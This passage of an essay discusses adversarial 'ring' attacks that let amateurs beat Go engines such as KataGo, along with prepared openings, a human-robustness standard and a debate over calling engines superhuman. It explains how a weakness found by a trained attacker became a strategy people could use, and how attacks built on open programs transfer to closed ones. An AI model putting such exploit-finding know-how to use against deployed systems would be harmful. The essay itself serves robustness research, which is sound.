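Nobody is known to have exploited the ring weakness before the trained attacker did. Finding it took a great deal of computing, but a strong amateur could then learn the trick from game records and use it without a computer's help during play.

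In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, Wu recalls that engines' misjudgment of ring-shaped groups first came to light around 2020 or 2021. Wu checked Leela Zero, ELF and probably MiniGo, another AlphaZero-style program, and found the same errors. So at least one person knew about the problem before the attacker existed. But there seems to have been no dependable way to reach a position with such a group from an empty board against an engine that was trying to win.

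Knowing that a weakness exists does not give a player a strategy for exploiting it. The attacker supplied a strategy that people could understand. It did not depend on one memorized sequence of moves, so Pelrine could adapt it to new games and other engines. The first working attack was hard to find, but people who understood it could find variations. Online players later found further kinds of ring positions themselves, and KataGo's developers added these to its training.

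This also weakens secrecy as a defense. Pelrine did not need KataGo's weights, its network's outputs or many practice games. Wang and colleagues point out that someone could develop an attack on an open program and then use it on a closed one.

### Prepared openings

Professionals have also used preparation against strong engines, with much smaller effects. One example is the Flying Dagger, a notoriously difficult corner opening. Early versions of KataGo played it badly until the developers added positions from it to the training data. Tseng and colleagues did not have those positions when they trained their transformer-based engine.

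Ryan Li, a 4-dan professional, played the Flying Dagger against that engine and gained a large early advantage. Li played accurately for the rest of the game and won. In a second game, Li agreed to avoid the opening and lost. Two games are weak evidence, but they illustrate a different use of prepared knowledge, in which the opening gave Li a lead that took professional skill to keep.

Shin Jinseo used the same opening, the Flying Dagger, for a different purpose in the second game of the July 2026 match against KataGo. Shin played the match with a two-stone head start, which 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, values at about 17 points. Shin chose the opening to fill up the board early and leave KataGo less room to catch up, and won the game by 4.5 points after 299 moves.

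Shin lost the first game heavily but won the third by 11.5 points (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). The time limits also favored Shin, who had five hours per game, then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not compute while Shin was thinking. According to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), the organizers intended the handicap stones and extra time to make the match roughly even.

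Shin, the world's best player, took a two-stone handicap against KataGo, while a strong amateur who knew the ring trick gave a KataGo bot a nine-stone handicap. The engines and playing conditions were different, so the eleven-stone gap is only a rough guide to the value of the trick. It is still much larger than the difference in skill between the two players, and Shin is the stronger one.

### Human-robustness

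Results like Pelrine's are possible because an engine can be much better than people on average and still make mistakes that few people would make. Tseng and colleagues define a test for such mistakes, in which an all-knowing observer can pause a system S at any point to let a person make some of its decisions. S is *human-robust* in an environment E if there is no point at which a person of ordinary skill, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better outcome than S.

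The details of this definition matter:

- "Ordinary skill" comes from patent law and means normal knowledge of a field, without genius. Substituting professionals or world champions makes the test harder to pass.
- The observer chooses when the person takes over. Otherwise the person would have to foresee the system's mistakes or outplay it all game.
- "Consistently" excludes lucky guesses, and "intentionally" excludes good moves made for bad reasons. Some beginners waste moves capturing stones that are already dead, for instance, and happen to remove stones that an attacker needs.
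- In Go, a substantially better outcome means a win instead of a loss. A stricter version would also count a change of more than about five points in the final score.
- The environment E is the set of opponents the system may face. Without this limit, an opponent that resigned whenever a person took over would make every program fail.

KataGo fails this test against the trained attackers. In a ring attack, the observer could pause the game while KataGo still had time to capture the attacker's inner group. An amateur could then capture that group, which has few liberties and no way to defend itself. Against the gift attack, the amateur would keep the two stones. Tseng and colleagues say that an amateur can find the right defense almost every time, and that none of the engines they tried to defend meets even the weakest version of the standard.

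One objection is that the pause gives the person a hint. Somebody asked to take over at move 200 may guess that the position is critical, whereas a player who has been winning easily for 199 moves may not be looking for danger. The hint can't matter much against the original attacker, because novices beat it over whole games without being told when to be careful. It might matter more against the later attacks, where the threat is harder to see.

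### Is KataGo superhuman?

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues from Pelrine's wins that even the strongest engines shouldn't be called superhuman. Its original title described Go as now "unsolved," but the author changed it after readers objected. A game is solved when its result under perfect play is known, and Go has never been solved.

One commenter raised the more substantial objection that the framing was misleading, because people were carrying out a plan that a program had found with perhaps 7 to 14 percent of the compute used to train KataGo. The author replied that chess players prepare with computers too, and that if a computer found a flaw in one of Magnus Carlsen's openings and a human used it to beat him, the human would still have won.

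The commenter answered that the comparison would be closer if someone had queried a simulation of Carlsen millions of times to find the flaw, and that at some point the engine would deserve the credit rather than the player. The author argued that the win would stop being the player's own only if the instructions were so simple that following them took no skill. Nobody can memorize every line of play, so the computer, like a human coach, has to provide a general idea that the player then applies in unfamiliar positions.

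Using the strategy seems to have taken general skill. Pelrine had to build and surround groups in new positions without help, and the failed attempts against later networks show that copying a recipe was not enough. But Pelrine's wins don't show that people could have found the strategy by themselves.

The same commenter first suggested that the flaw was peculiar to KataGo, but withdrew this after the research team described its results against other engines. Wu joined the discussion mainly to explain the cause. Small rings around a single empty point cause no trouble because they are common in training. Wu estimated that large rings whose safety is in doubt arise naturally in fewer than 0.1 percent of games, and was more than 70 percent confident that this rarity, together with the way convolutional networks pass information, was the main explanation. The later transformer experiment counts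 against only the convolutional part of that explanation.

If such positions are that rare, they barely affect an engine's results in ordinary games, so KataGo can be superhuman in those games and still lose to an amateur who knows how to create them. The forum post's title is too strong if "superhuman" means playing better than any person in normal games, but it is right about the KataGo of early 2023 if the word means that no person can beat the engine consistently.
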